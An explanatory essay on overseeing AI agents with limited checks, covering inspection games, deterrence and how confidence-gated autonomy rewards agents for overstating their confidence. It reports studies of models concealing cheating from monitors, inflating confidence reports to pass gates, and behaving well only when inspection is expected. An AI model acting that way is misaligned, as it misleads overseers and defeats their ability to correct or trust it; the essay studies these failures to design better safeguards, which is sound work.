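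Tong's example is a warehouse robot that wants to make a fast, long-reach grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. For this operator, the grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she values the grab at

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

That is above zero, so she trusts the robot. A question costs 100 and wouldn't change her mind, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls into the aisle. Both would have preferred to stop, and the robot knew about the hazard.

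The accident is avoidable if both understand that the robot asks only about hazards. The operator still chooses before she knows whether it has asked, but her choice matters only if it has, so she can assume the proposal is worth −840 and decide to stop it. The robot gives a 50% chance that she is the kind of operator who would want to stop. When there is a hazard, asking is worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Hazards occur 30% of the time, so the arrangement gains an average of 96 per proposal.

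When the agent knows something the operator doesn't, its decision to ask gives her information, but only if it sometimes doesn't ask. A robot that asked about every grab would leave the operator with her original 30% estimate, and she would go back to trusting it. Tong suggests designing the interface so that questions are rare enough to be informative.

The gap between the two arrangements widens when checking is scarce. If the operator learns nothing from the robot's questions, she looks only when she thinks the chance of a hazard is above 34%. That threshold rises to 57% if looking costs 300 instead of nothing. If she knows that a question means a hazard, she should still look at that cost, because looking avoids a loss of 840. The robot should then ask if it estimates at least a 19% chance that she would want to stop, up from 12% when looking was free.

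An operator who ignores the meaning of questions can still learn from accidents, but slowly if the evidence is weak. Suppose a hazardous setup triggers an alarm in 20% of runs and a sound one in 10%, and she starts out thinking there is only a 5% chance that the setup is hazardous. By Tong's formula, she needs an average of between 51 and 67 runs to become suspicious enough to look. If the robot asks only about hazards, and she takes that into account from the next round on, one question is enough. This works only if the robot's goals match hers. A robot rewarded for speed could gain by not asking about the bracket.

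### Random inspections

Inspection games don't assume a shared goal. An inspector with limited resources tries to make another party follow rules that it would gain by breaking. She checks at random, so the party can't tell which actions it could cheat on without being caught. These games were first used to analyze arms control in the 1960s, and later auditing and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002).

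For an AI agent, let g be its gain from one act of misconduct, α the share of actions inspected, q the catch rate and P the penalty. If the agent keeps the gain even when an inspector catches it, misconduct is worth g − α × q × P on average, and good behaviour is worth zero. Misconduct therefore doesn't pay when

α × q × P ≥ g.

With a gain of 1, a penalty of 20 and a catch rate of 0.5, the inspection rate has to be at least 1 / (0.5 × 20), or 10%. (At exactly 10% the agent is indifferent, so the overseer would want slightly more.) If the reviewers can make m inspections a day, the most actions they can support is

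m × q × P / g.

Fifty inspections a day therefore support 500 actions. If half the reviewers go on holiday, the limit falls to 250. The agent can still take the same kinds of action, but it has to hold any beyond the limit. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), an offender who gets caught also fails to make the illegal profit. Applying that assumption here would raise the limit from 500 to 525.

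The limit also depends on the catch rate. At 17%, the early-session figure for the testers in Anthropic's study, 50 inspections support 170 actions. At 5%, 50 inspections support only 50 actions, so the reviewers would have to inspect every one.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends raising the catch rate, the share of deficiencies an auditor detects in the controls inspected, rather than adding auditors. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects 80% of the deficiencies in those, so each deficiency has a 32% chance of being detected in one audit and about a 69% chance over three. But perfect inspections of the same 8 controls would raise the 32% only to 40%, while inspecting all 20 at the current catch rate would raise it to 80%. Better inspections should come first when they cost less than inspecting more controls, as automated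 ones may, or when the catch rate is as low as the testers'.

A single inspection rate is wasteful if the agent gains more from some kinds of misconduct than from others. Suppose misconduct offers a gain of 0.5 on 400 of the 500 actions and a gain of 3 on the other 100. Inspecting 10% of all actions deters misconduct only for gains up to 1, so it fails for the second group. Inspecting 5% of the first group and 30% of the second deters misconduct in both, with the same total of 50 inspections. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies audit plans like this, in which the overseer has a fixed audit budget and announces a separate inspection probability for each type of report.

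### Why the overseer has to commit in advance

If agents behave well, inspections find nothing, and a busy overseer will be tempted to skip them. Agents then have a reason to misbehave again. In the basic inspection game, the equilibrium rate of misconduct equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching someone. If an inspection costs $10 and a catch is worth $200, 5% of actions will be bad. If an inspection costs $40 at night, the rate rises to 20%.

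The agent's penalty doesn't appear in that calculation. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that how often each side inspects or misbehaves depends on the other side's payoffs, so a harsher penalty reduces inspections and leaves misconduct unchanged. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds the same effect in a model of a language model and its auditor, where stronger penalties weaken the auditor's incentive to inspect.

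The overseer can avoid this by committing to an inspection rate before the agent acts. A random number generator could choose which actions to inspect, and the company could require reviewers to inspect all of them, even after months without a problem.

The agent also shouldn't be able to count the inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with a fixed number of visits who faces someone who can see each visit. Suppose she has one visit to make in four hours, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain. Her best plan is to visit with probability 20% in each of the first three hours and 40% in the last. If she commits to this plan, the other player behaves until she has visited, then breaks the rules in every remaining hour, which averages 1.2 violations.

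A company can prevent this by hiding which actions the reviewers have inspected, or by having them sample the whole day's log afterwards. Predictable triggers cause a similar problem. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to triggered ones so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

### What a penalty is to a trained model

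The volume limit is a poor filter by itself. If reviewers inspect 10% of actions and catch half of the bad ones they inspect, they stop or discover only 5% of all bad actions. Nearly all the protection has to come from deterrence, and it isn't clear what would deter a language model.

Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely, without assuming that the model thinks about rewards. Penalties in that sense can work. In their experiments, a controller that kept adjusting the rewards of a small coding model and its auditor reduced the coding model's hallucinations by up to 52%. But catching a bad deletion doesn't change how the model behaves later unless a developer uses the result for training.

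Training on the result can also teach the model to hide its cheating. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that a task is impossible. Suppose a successful cheat earns 1, cheating reduces the payoff by 0.05 and concealment reduces it by another 0.05. A monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and the developer withholds the reward whenever it detects cheating. On an impossible task, the expected payoff is then 0.05 for open cheating, 0.6 for concealed cheating and zero for giving up. Training therefore favours concealment, and the developer sees fewer alarms. Withholding the reward would eliminate the cheating only if the monitor caught more than 90% of concealed cheating.

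A fine on top of the lost reward can help if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the fine in this example would have to exceed 2.4 times the reward. If the monitor flags both equally often, no fine is large enough. In the volume formula, q therefore has to be the catch rate for misconduct the agent has learned to conceal. If that rate is 0.1 instead of 0.5, fifty inspections support 100 actions. Testing the monitor with planted errors that are easy to spot won't reveal the difference.

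Hochberg's model predicts that the penalty restores honest work on tasks the agent is confident it can solve. For other tasks, the developer can fix the flaw that makes cheating worthwhile, or reward honest reports that a task is impossible. In the example, a reward above 0.6 would make reporting more attractive than concealed cheating. Reviewers would have to check some of these reports, which also uses up capacity. The model is simple, but it fits an experiment by Baker and colleagues that Hochberg cites. They penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model detected it cheating, and after long training it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent.

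Random inspections are useful even if penalties don't deter the model, because they can expose a recurring fault. If each bad action has a 5% chance of discovery, reviewers have a 64% chance of finding at least one of 20 bad actions, and a 95% chance of finding at least one of 60. The overseer can then withdraw the agent's permissions, which prevents further harm whatever the model has learned. By then, dozens of bad actions may already have taken effect.

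### Acts that no later penalty can deter

Even if an overseer inspects every action, she can't deter an agent that stands to gain more than q × P, the catch rate times the penalty. With a catch rate of 0.5 and a penalty of 20, that limit is 10. She also can't raise the penalty indefinitely, because she can do little to an agent beyond shutting it down and retraining the model.

Research on nuclear smuggling deals with the same problem. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* (Haphuriwat and colleagues, 2011) concludes that inspectors would probably have to check every container unless the country can threaten very costly retaliation. Partial inspection could deter smugglers in theory, but perhaps not in practice. *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* adds that smugglers may not believe a threat announced in advance.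 A company that depends on its coding agent has similar trouble making a threat to switch it off believable, because it may well switch the agent back on the next day.

Deterrence also does nothing about honest mistakes, because the threat of a penalty can't prevent an error that the agent doesn't recognise as one.

Inspectors also have to act in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* studies agreements with a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails its purpose. For a column that the company can restore, this might be several hours, so checking a sample of the day's log could be soon enough. For a deletion like the one at PocketOS, the check has to come before the deletion.

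The overseer therefore has to set aside some checks for irreversible actions before calculating the volume limit. If the agent proposes ten such actions a day and reviewers examine each one before it runs, 40 of the 50 daily checks remain for random inspections, which is enough for 400 reversible actions. On a day with only ten checks, the agent could still carry out the irreversible actions that pass review, but it would have to hold any other action that requires a chance of inspection.

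## Why gating autonomy on confidence invites overstatement

An overseer with only a few checks a day needs a quick way to decide where to use them. The agent's own confidence is an obvious candidate because it takes almost no effort to collect. A *gate* is a rule that approves an action when a reported number is high enough. For example, the company could let its coding agent delete a database column without review whenever the agent reports at least an 80% chance that the deletion is safe.

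When an agent's reported confidence determines what it may do, an agent that gains by acting can also gain by reporting higher confidence. The company can limit this overstatement, but not eliminate it, by scoring the reports against what happened and rewarding accurate ones.

### Scoring rules that reward the truth

A *scoring rule* pays a forecaster according to the probability she stated and what then happened. It is *proper* if no other report has a better expected score than her real estimate, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. The best-known example is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. If r is the reported chance of success, and the outcome ω is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

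score = −(r − ω)².

Suppose an agent thinks an action has a 70% chance of success. If it reports 0.7, it loses 0.09 when the action succeeds and 0.49 when it fails, for an average loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 0.8, the average loss is 0.22, and if it reports 1, the average loss is 0.30. For a real chance p, the expected loss is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is the same whatever the agent reports, and the first is zero only when r equals p. An agent that cares only about its score should therefore report the truth.

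Some rules that look just as reasonable don't have this property. If the penalty were the distance between r and ω instead of the squared distance, the agent would lose 0.42 on average by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1, so it should claim to be certain.

The square also makes small overstatements very cheap. Overstating by ten percentage points costs 0.01 on average, and overstating by one point costs 0.0001.

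### Adding a reward for being allowed to act

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent that receives a score for accuracy and a separate reward when the gate approves its action. Let w_C be the weight on accuracy and w_A the prize for approval. (They also multiply the prize by the value of the task, which equals 1 here.) The agent's payoff is

w_C × score + w_A if the gate approves.

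Say the gate has a threshold t, and the agent's real chance p is below it. If the agent reports p, it loses no accuracy, but the gate refuses. If it reports exactly t, it loses w_C × (t − p)² in accuracy and gains w_A. A report between p and t loses accuracy without gaining approval, and a report above t loses more accuracy than necessary. The agent therefore does best by overstating when

w_A / w_C > (t − p)².

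With a threshold of 0.8 and a ratio of 0.01, this holds whenever the gap is less than 0.1, so every task with a real chance between 0.7 and 0.8 gets a report of 0.8.

| Real chance of success | Accuracy lost by reporting 0.8 | Best report | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0400 | 0.60 | Held |
| 69% | 0.0121 | 0.69 | Held |
| 71% | 0.0081 | 0.80 | Goes ahead |
| 79% | 0.0001 | 0.80 | Goes ahead |
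| 90% | – | 0.90 | Goes ahead |

Giving more weight to accuracy narrows the range of probabilities that the agent overstates but never eliminates it. For the agent to honestly report a 79% chance of success, the company would have to weight accuracy at least 10,000 times as heavily as the prize, and at that minimum weight the agent would still overstate a 79.5% chance.

Overstating confidence can do harm. An 80% threshold makes sense if a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good. An action with a 71% chance of success then has an expected value of 0.71 − 4 × 0.29 = −0.45, but it passes the gate if its reported confidence is 80% or higher.

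The harm can be greater when checking is scarce. In the night example, the threshold for deleting a column rose to 99%. With the same ratio of 0.01, the agent would report 0.99 for any deletion whose real chance of being correct was above 89%, so the chance of an error could be as high as 11% instead of 1%. If the agent's reward depends on finishing quickly, the prize also grows at night, because a refused action waits until morning. A ratio of 0.04 would let through deletions with a chance of being correct as low as 79%.

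The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, helps at such high thresholds because it penalizes false near-certainty much more heavily. With the same ratio of 0.01, an agent would report 0.99 only if its real chance was above about 97.3%. An agent just below the threshold would still overstate its confidence, as it would under any strictly proper score.

The company could also replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one, so that the chance of approval rises with the report. For a smooth gate and a small prize, the agent inflates its report by about

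(w_A / 2w_C) × the slope of the gate.

A gate that separates good actions from bad ones more sharply also gives the agent more reason to overstate its confidence. If the chance of approval equals the reported chance of success, the slope is 1, and a ratio of 0.01 inflates reports by only half a percentage point. But that gate would approve an action with a 40% chance of success about 40% of the time. If approval instead rises from never to always between reports of 0.75 and 0.85, the slope is 10, and the same ratio inflates reports in the middle of that range by five points.

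Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove a general version of this conflict. Whenever some gate could approve exactly the actions the overseer wants, her best gate is never linear. She can get exactly those approvals with a sharp threshold if she raises it to offset the inflation, but the reports are still inflated.

### Experts with a stake in the decision

The conflict between accuracy and influence predates AI agents. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who must decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. She will rent the hall if the chance of rain is above some threshold, so she asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner and wants her to rent it. A scoring rule that works for a disinterested forecaster may not stop this one from exaggerating the chance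 of rain.

Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster so that the payment plus the forecaster's benefit from the mayor's decision forms a proper score. This restores honest reporting if the mayor knows exactly what the forecaster stands to gain. If she has only a rough idea, Boutilier shows how she can limit the incentive to misreport, though generally not remove it. To apply this remedy to a coding agent, the developer would have to know how much the agent's training has rewarded it for acting.

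Even an expert with no stake in the decision can have a reason to mislead. Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a decision maker who asks an expert for each action's chance of success, then takes the action the expert rates most likely to succeed. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule, one that treats successes and failures alike, gives the expert good incentives.

Suppose action A has a 60% chance of success and action B has a 10% chance. If the expert is honest, the decision maker takes A, and the expert's expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the expert falsely reports 5% for A, the decision maker takes B. B's outcome is easier to predict, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Nobody finds out that the report about A was false, because nobody tries A. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes the same incentive to steer the decision maker towards the less variable action.

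Lovén and colleagues credit this earlier work with identifying the basic conflict between calibration and autonomy. They add the agent's choice of action to the problem and work out how large the inflation is.

### The trilemma

Lovén and colleagues' main theorem proves that an agent can't have maximum helpfulness, calibration and autonomy all at once. *Helpfulness* means that it always chooses the action with the highest reward. *Calibration* means that its reported confidence equals its real chance of success on every task. *Full autonomy* means that the gate approves everything it proposes.

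The theorem assumes that the agent knows its chance of success and the overseer doesn't, that the accuracy of the agent's reports is scored with a strictly proper scoring rule, and that on some tasks the most helpful action has a chance of success below the gate's threshold. On such a task, an agent that is both helpful and calibrated proposes that action and reports its real chance of success. The gate then blocks the action, so the agent doesn't have full autonomy.

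With a sharp gate, any two of the properties are possible together. Suppose deleting the column would speed up the billing report the most but has only a 72% chance of being safe. Adding an index, a lookup table that makes searches faster, would help less but has a 95% chance. The agent can then behave in any of these ways:

- **Helpful and calibrated:** it proposes the deletion, reports 72% and waits for approval.
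- **Helpful and autonomous:** it proposes the deletion, reports 80% and goes ahead.
- **Calibrated and autonomous:** it adds the index, reports 95% and goes ahead.

The last of these requires every task to have an alternative safe enough to pass the gate.

The theorem is nearly true by definition, since a gate that approved every honest report wouldn't restrict anything. An overseer who installs a gate doesn't want the agent to have full autonomy, so an agent that reports 72% and waits is doing what she hoped for. The practical problem is that the agent can gain more by reporting 80% instead, under the conditions given by the inequality derived above.

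The definition of helpfulness also leaves out what happens to held actions. An agent that proposes the deletion counts as fully helpful even if the deletion waits all night and nobody ever reviews it.

Gating requires a stricter kind of calibration than the usual tests measure, because they check only how often a model is right at each level of confidence. Suppose an agent has ten tasks, seven with a 95% chance of success and three with a 72% chance. If it reports 88% for all ten, it passes the gate every time. It will also be right about 88% of the time, so it would pass the usual test, but the overseer can't tell which three tasks needed a check.

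### How training can produce inflation without a plan

A language model can learn to overstate its confidence without calculating any of this. Its confidence reports vary somewhat from one attempt to the next, and reinforcement learning favours the ones that receive more reward.

Suppose the real chance is 0.72, and the model reports 0.62 half the time and 0.82 the other half. Both reports are off by 0.10, so each loses 0.01 in accuracy score. But the 0.82 report passes the gate and earns a reward of 0.01, which offsets its loss. Training therefore pushes the reports upwards, even if the model has no goal of its own and doesn't know the gate exists.

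Lovén and colleagues prove that any positive prize creates this push when the score is the Brier score and the reports vary symmetrically around the truth, as in a bell curve. The push exists even on tasks where a calculating agent would stay honest because the gap is too wide. A report that strays above the threshold by chance earns the prize, while one that strays equally far below the truth does not.

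With a sharp gate, a model that starts out honest and hardly varies its reports may still stay honest. Moving from 0.72 to 0.73 loses accuracy and gains nothing, so training never reaches the reward for reporting 0.80. If the variation is lopsided, the pressure to overstate can disappear or even become pressure to understate. The result shows that honest reporting is unstable under many kinds of training, but it doesn't predict what a particular training run will produce.

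### Selecting answers by accuracy and approval

Lovén and colleagues tested the mechanism on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model, with 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. The model answered each question up to 32 times. The researchers calculated each answer's confidence from the probabilities the model had assigned to its words. An answer earned a bonus if its confidence reached a threshold, and software kept the answer with the best total of Brier score and bonus.

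The experiment covered 540 configurations, which differed in the number of answer choices, the size of the bonus, the threshold and the random seed. The model's real chance of answering each question correctly was estimated from 20 separate attempts. With a threshold of 0.7, that chance was too low on 72 of the 100 questions.

Without a bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the average Brier loss compared with taking a single answer. Adding a bonus worth four times the weight on accuracy raised the loss by 41%. The confidence of the chosen answers also bunched just above the threshold. On questions where the real chance was below 0.7, about 66% of the answers chosen under the bonus had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. Choosing answers at random didn't produce the bunching.

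The researchers made five predictions in advance, and all five held. They later revised the statistical tests for two of the predictions and disclosed both versions. All five also held for two other small open models, Gemma 2 and Yi, though inflation tended to grow less strongly with the bonus in those models.

The experiment shows that selecting for this combination of accuracy and approval favours inflated reports. It doesn't show a model learning to inflate, because the software only chose among answers the model had already given. Even the smallest bonus was large, at a quarter of the weight on accuracy. By the formula, when the threshold is 0.7, a bonus of that size is enough for overstatement to raise the expected score for any real chance above 20%. Neither a bonus as small as the 0.01 in the database example nor gradient training of a large model has been tested.

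### When only reputation limits the agent

Many users never score an agent's confidence reports, but they remember its failures. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) ask whether wanting to keep a good reputation is enough to make an agent honest.

In their game, a user has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.5, or she can pay an agent 0.1 to try. Delegating is better if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. Each task is either easy for the agent, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. The agent knows which kind of task it is and reports either 85% or 15%. It collects the 0.1 whether or not it succeeds.

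The game has two rounds. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever brings in the most fees. The user doesn't know which kind she has, or how often its tasks are easy. After each round she updates her beliefs about both, but she sees the agent's success or failure only if she delegated.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is never an equilibrium. Suppose the user expects every agent to be honest. If an agent reports an 85% chance of success and fails, the user puts it down to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway. A strategic agent can then report 85% on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Every strategic agent would do this, so the user's trust would be misplaced.

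How often a strategic agent overstates depends on what a failure does to its reputation. If the user would keep delegating after a failure, the agent should overstate on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, it has to compare the two fees. Let δ be the weight it gives to the first round, and 1 − δ the weight on the second. Overstating on a hard task brings in the fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next one, so it is always worthwhile when

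δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ),

which means δ above about 46%. A more patient agent overstates only some of the time. It doesn't stop altogether, because if it did, the user would go back to forgiving failures and overstating would again cost nothing.

*Under-reporting*, or claiming low confidence on an easy task, can also benefit the agent, but only in unusual conditions. A declined task leaves no evidence about the agent, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by getting the user to decline. If the user delegates only after high reports, an honest low report on a hard task is enough to make the user decline, and the agent has no reason to under-report on easy ones.

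That changes if the user considers a low report at least as good a sign as a high one. She can reasonably do so only if she thinks fewer than half of agents are honest, because honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks. A strategic agent then reports low confidence on easy tasks to get the work. It also reports high confidence on some hard tasks, so that she may decline them and never see it fail. In this game, an agent that understates its confidence on easy tasks therefore always overstates it on some hard ones.

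### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, play the agent in the first round. They told it whether its chance of success was 85% or 15%, so a false report couldn't be an honest mistake about its ability. They tried 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the first round, and collected 3,999 valid reports.

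The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and low confidence on only about 2% of the tasks it would probably complete. It overstated less than a perfectly strategic agent would. In 16 of the combinations, such an agent would overstate on every hard task, but the model did so on 72%. This was partly because it underestimated the user's trust. In cases where she would always delegate after a high report, it expected her to do so 68% of the time on average.

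The prompt told the model that it was a "strategic" agent, that its report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. The test therefore measures how far a model will overstate when asked to win a game that rewards overstatement, not how often it would do so unprompted. The results also depended on the prompt's wording, with the share of overstated hard tasks ranging up to 86% under other versions.

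Arghal and colleagues estimated how much users lose by comparing these reports with perfectly honest ones. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of what she could have gained by delegating. About 71% of that loss came from information missing from the reports, so even a user who knew exactly how often the agent overstated its confidence couldn't recover that part of the loss.

Suppose a strategic agent gets 50 easy and 50 hard tasks in a single round. Compared with doing the work herself, the user gains 0.25 on average by delegating an easy task and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. If the agent reports honestly, she delegates the 50 easy tasks and gains 12.5. Instead, it reports high confidence on about 49 easy and 28 hard tasks. If she delegates all 77, she gains about 12.3 on the easy ones and loses 12.6 on the hard ones, so she would do slightly better without the agent.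 Even if she knows that it overstates its confidence, she can't tell which of the 77 tasks are easy.

The 68% figure rests partly on an assumption. The experiment covered only the first round, and Arghal and colleagues assumed that in the second round a strategic agent overstates on every hard task. About two-thirds of the loss falls in that second round. The share of gains lost is also larger when more of the agents the user might face are strategic.

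### Inflation and ordinary overconfidence

*Inflation* is the amount by which an agent's reported confidence exceeds its real estimate. In ordinary miscalibration, the estimate itself is wrong. Suppose two agents both report 80% confidence and succeed 70% of the time. The first believes it has an 80% chance, while the second correctly estimates 70% but reports 80% to pass the gate. Their records look the same, so a calibration test like the one that found GPT-5.6-sol overconfident can't distinguish inflation from miscalibration.

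The difference matters when the company tries to correct the reports. If software converts every 80% into 70%, the first agent's reports become accurate and its actions no longer pass the gate. But if training continues with the correction in place, the second agent can learn to report whatever number the software converts into 80%.

One way to separate the two is to ask the same model the same questions with and without something depending on the answer. Arghal and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice mathematics questions, without telling the model its chance of being right. They asked each question once plainly and once as part of the game, which gave 1,088 pairs.

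| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Share of answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The 9.6 points of overconfidence in the plain condition are ordinary miscalibration, since nothing depended on the report. The game doubled the gap between confidence and accuracy, but strategic inflation can't explain the whole increase. Only about 3.5 points of it came from higher confidence. The other 6.1 came from worse answers, and Arghal and colleagues couldn't identify why the game lowered accuracy.

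The reports also became less useful for deciding which answers to check. When the model was asked plainly, its average confidence was 28.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. In the game, the difference was 13.9 points, and more than half of all reports were exactly 100%.

### Whether current agents have this incentive

These results don't show that today's deployed agents have learned to inflate their confidence in order to act. They would learn this only if training rewarded them for getting past such a gate. Lovén and colleagues argue that common training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, don't score calibration at all. They think models trained this way sound overconfident because human raters prefer confident answers, and that better training data could correct this. They expect the trilemma to apply once developers start scoring confidence reports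 for accuracy. Their argument concerns published methods, and individual companies may train their agents differently.

In Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, a separate model judges the action, so the agent can't gain permission just by stating high confidence. An agent could still learn to describe its actions in a way that gets them approved, which would have the same effect as overstating its confidence.

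A developer could also reward autonomy by accident. Suppose a company trains an agent on complete tasks, rewards it only for finished work, and keeps an 80% confidence gate in place during training. Only actions that pass the gate can earn the reward, so approval is valuable to the agent. If nothing scores its confidence reports for accuracy, w_C is zero and overstatement carries no penalty. The agent should then report at least 80% confidence on every task, including those it expects to fail, as long as a failed action scores no worse than a held one.

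## Safeguards that do not rely on the agent's own word

An agent whose training rewards both accuracy and approval inflates its confidence by a predictable amount, so an overseer can correct for the inflation when setting the gate. Other safeguards get the estimate from a source other than the agent, compare the agent's reports with results, or limit what it can do regardless of what it reports. All of them need some checking, and some fail much sooner than others when checks become scarce.

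### Raising the bar

Suppose an action is worth taking if it has at least an 80% chance of success, and the prize for approval is 0.01 times the weight on accuracy. With the gate at 80%, the agent can get anything above 70% approved by overstating its confidence. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the overseer can correct for this by moving the gate up until an action exactly at break-even is no longer worth exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the new bar is

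break-even chance + √(w_A / w_C) = 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9.

For an action with a 79% chance, the agent would now lose 0.0121 in accuracy by reporting 90% to gain a prize of 0.01, so it reports 79% and the gate holds the action. For one with an 81% chance, it loses only 0.0081, so it reports 90% and the action goes ahead. Above 90%, the agent reports the true chance and the action passes. The gate approves exactly the right actions, even though every report for an action between 80% and 90% is false.

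The bar is the same whether most tasks are easy or hard. By contrast, the best reserve price in an auction depends on how much buyers tend to value the item, so a seller who misjudges this sets the wrong price.

The false reports still do harm if anyone else relies on them. An engineer who sorts her morning reading by confidence can't tell the 81% actions from the 89% ones, and no correction will recover the difference. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a clinician who reads a triage score that was meant for an approval gate.

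The overseer also has to know the ratio of the prize to the accuracy weight, which depends on how the developer trained the agent. If the ratio is really 0.02, a bar at 90% lets through actions with a chance as low as 76%. If it is 0.0025, the same bar holds back good actions with a chance between 80% and 85%. The ratio may also vary by task. Lovén and colleagues point out that when approval is worth more on some tasks than on others, one bar may not sort them all correctly, so a company might need a separate bar for each kind of task.

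The highest possible report is 100%, so an agent that overstates an 80% chance can lose at most 0.2², or 0.04. If the ratio is above 0.04, no bar works, because the agent gains by claiming certainty on some actions below break-even and the overseer can't set the bar above 100%.

### Why the gate must be steep

A company might prefer a gradual gate, so that one percentage point of confidence doesn't decide whether an action is approved. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a gradual gate can sort actions perfectly, but only if the chance of approval rises fast enough as reported confidence increases. Under the Brier score, the minimum slope is 2 divided by the distance between break-even and the bar. Here that is 2 / 0.1 = 20, so each extra point of reported confidence must add at least 20 points to the chance of approval. A gate that goes from never approving at 85% to always approving at 90% just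 meets this condition.

If approval rises from never at 80% to always at 90%, the slope is only 10. An extra point of reported confidence then adds so little chance of approval that the agent stops inflating its report at five points above the truth. It reports a 78% chance as 83%, which the gate approves 30% of the time, and an 82% chance as 87%, which the gate approves only 70% of the time. The company therefore approves some actions it should block and blocks some it should approve. Small shortfalls in slope matter much less, because near the required slope the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall. Halving the shortfall there cuts the loss to about an eighth.

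### When nobody scores most outcomes

This model assumes that every report is scored against what happened, but a company with few reviewers can't score them all. Lovén and Tarkoma don't analyse partial checking, but their formula can be extended to it. Suppose reviewers check and score a random share v of outcomes, and the agent can't tell which ones. The average penalty for inflation is then multiplied by v, while the value of approval stays the same. The ratio therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.01 / v.

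| Share of outcomes scored | Ratio | Bar that sorts correctly | Lowest chance that passes if the bar stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 94% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.04 | 100% | 70% |
| 10% | 0.10 | None | 58% |

No confidence bar works when reviewers score fewer than a quarter of outcomes. If the company leaves the bar at 90% while its reviewers score only a tenth of outcomes, the agent can get approval for an action with a 58% chance of success. If a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, that action produces an average net loss of about 1.1 times the benefit of one success. The confidence gate therefore loosens as checking becomes scarce, even though nobody has changed its settings.

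Under the logarithmic score, a bar always exists because the penalty for false certainty is unlimited. With the same weights, the bar would be about 93.5% when reviewers score a tenth of outcomes and about 99.94% when they score a hundredth. At the higher bar, whether the agent could act would depend on a few hundredths of a percentage point in its report.

Lovén and Tarkoma offer another solution for when the prize is too large for any bar to work. The gate approves a random share of the reports of 100% and nothing lower. This reduces the expected prize enough that claiming certainty is worthwhile only for actions at or above break-even. With the numbers here, the share to approve is 4v, so the gate approves 40% of the top reports if reviewers score 10% of outcomes, and 20% if they score 5%. This throttle follows from the agent's incentives alone and doesn't assume that errors do more harm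 at night.

The rule is wasteful, though. At 10%, the gate holds 60% of the good actions, even among those with a 99% chance of success, because the agent reports 100% for all of them. The random draw also has to be final, because an agent that could resubmit a refused action would have a 78% chance of approval within three tries. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the rule is the best of those that block nearly everything below break-even, but they leave open whether a rule that let a few bad actions through would do better overall.

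### Scaling up the scores

The company could instead leave the bar at 90% and multiply each score by 1 / v. A failed action reported at 90% normally loses 0.81. If reviewers score one outcome in ten, the same action loses 8.1 when they score it and nothing otherwise. The average penalty is the same as under full checking, so the ratio returns to 0.01.

With this repair, reviewers still have to score at least as many outcomes as before, because scores vary far more from one action to the next and training needs about ten times as many actions to achieve the same result. The repair also fails if the training software caps large penalties, or if reviewers choose the quickest cases instead of a random sample. An agent that can tell which actions reviewers will skip can overstate its confidence on those.

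*Joint Scoring Rules* raises similar objections to an older fix, in which the decision maker sometimes takes an action at random and divides the expert's score by the probability of choosing it. People often can't commit to taking a bad action at random, they may not know the exact probabilities, and very small probabilities require very large amounts of data. Random checks avoid the first problem because a reviewer can examine a bad action without taking it.

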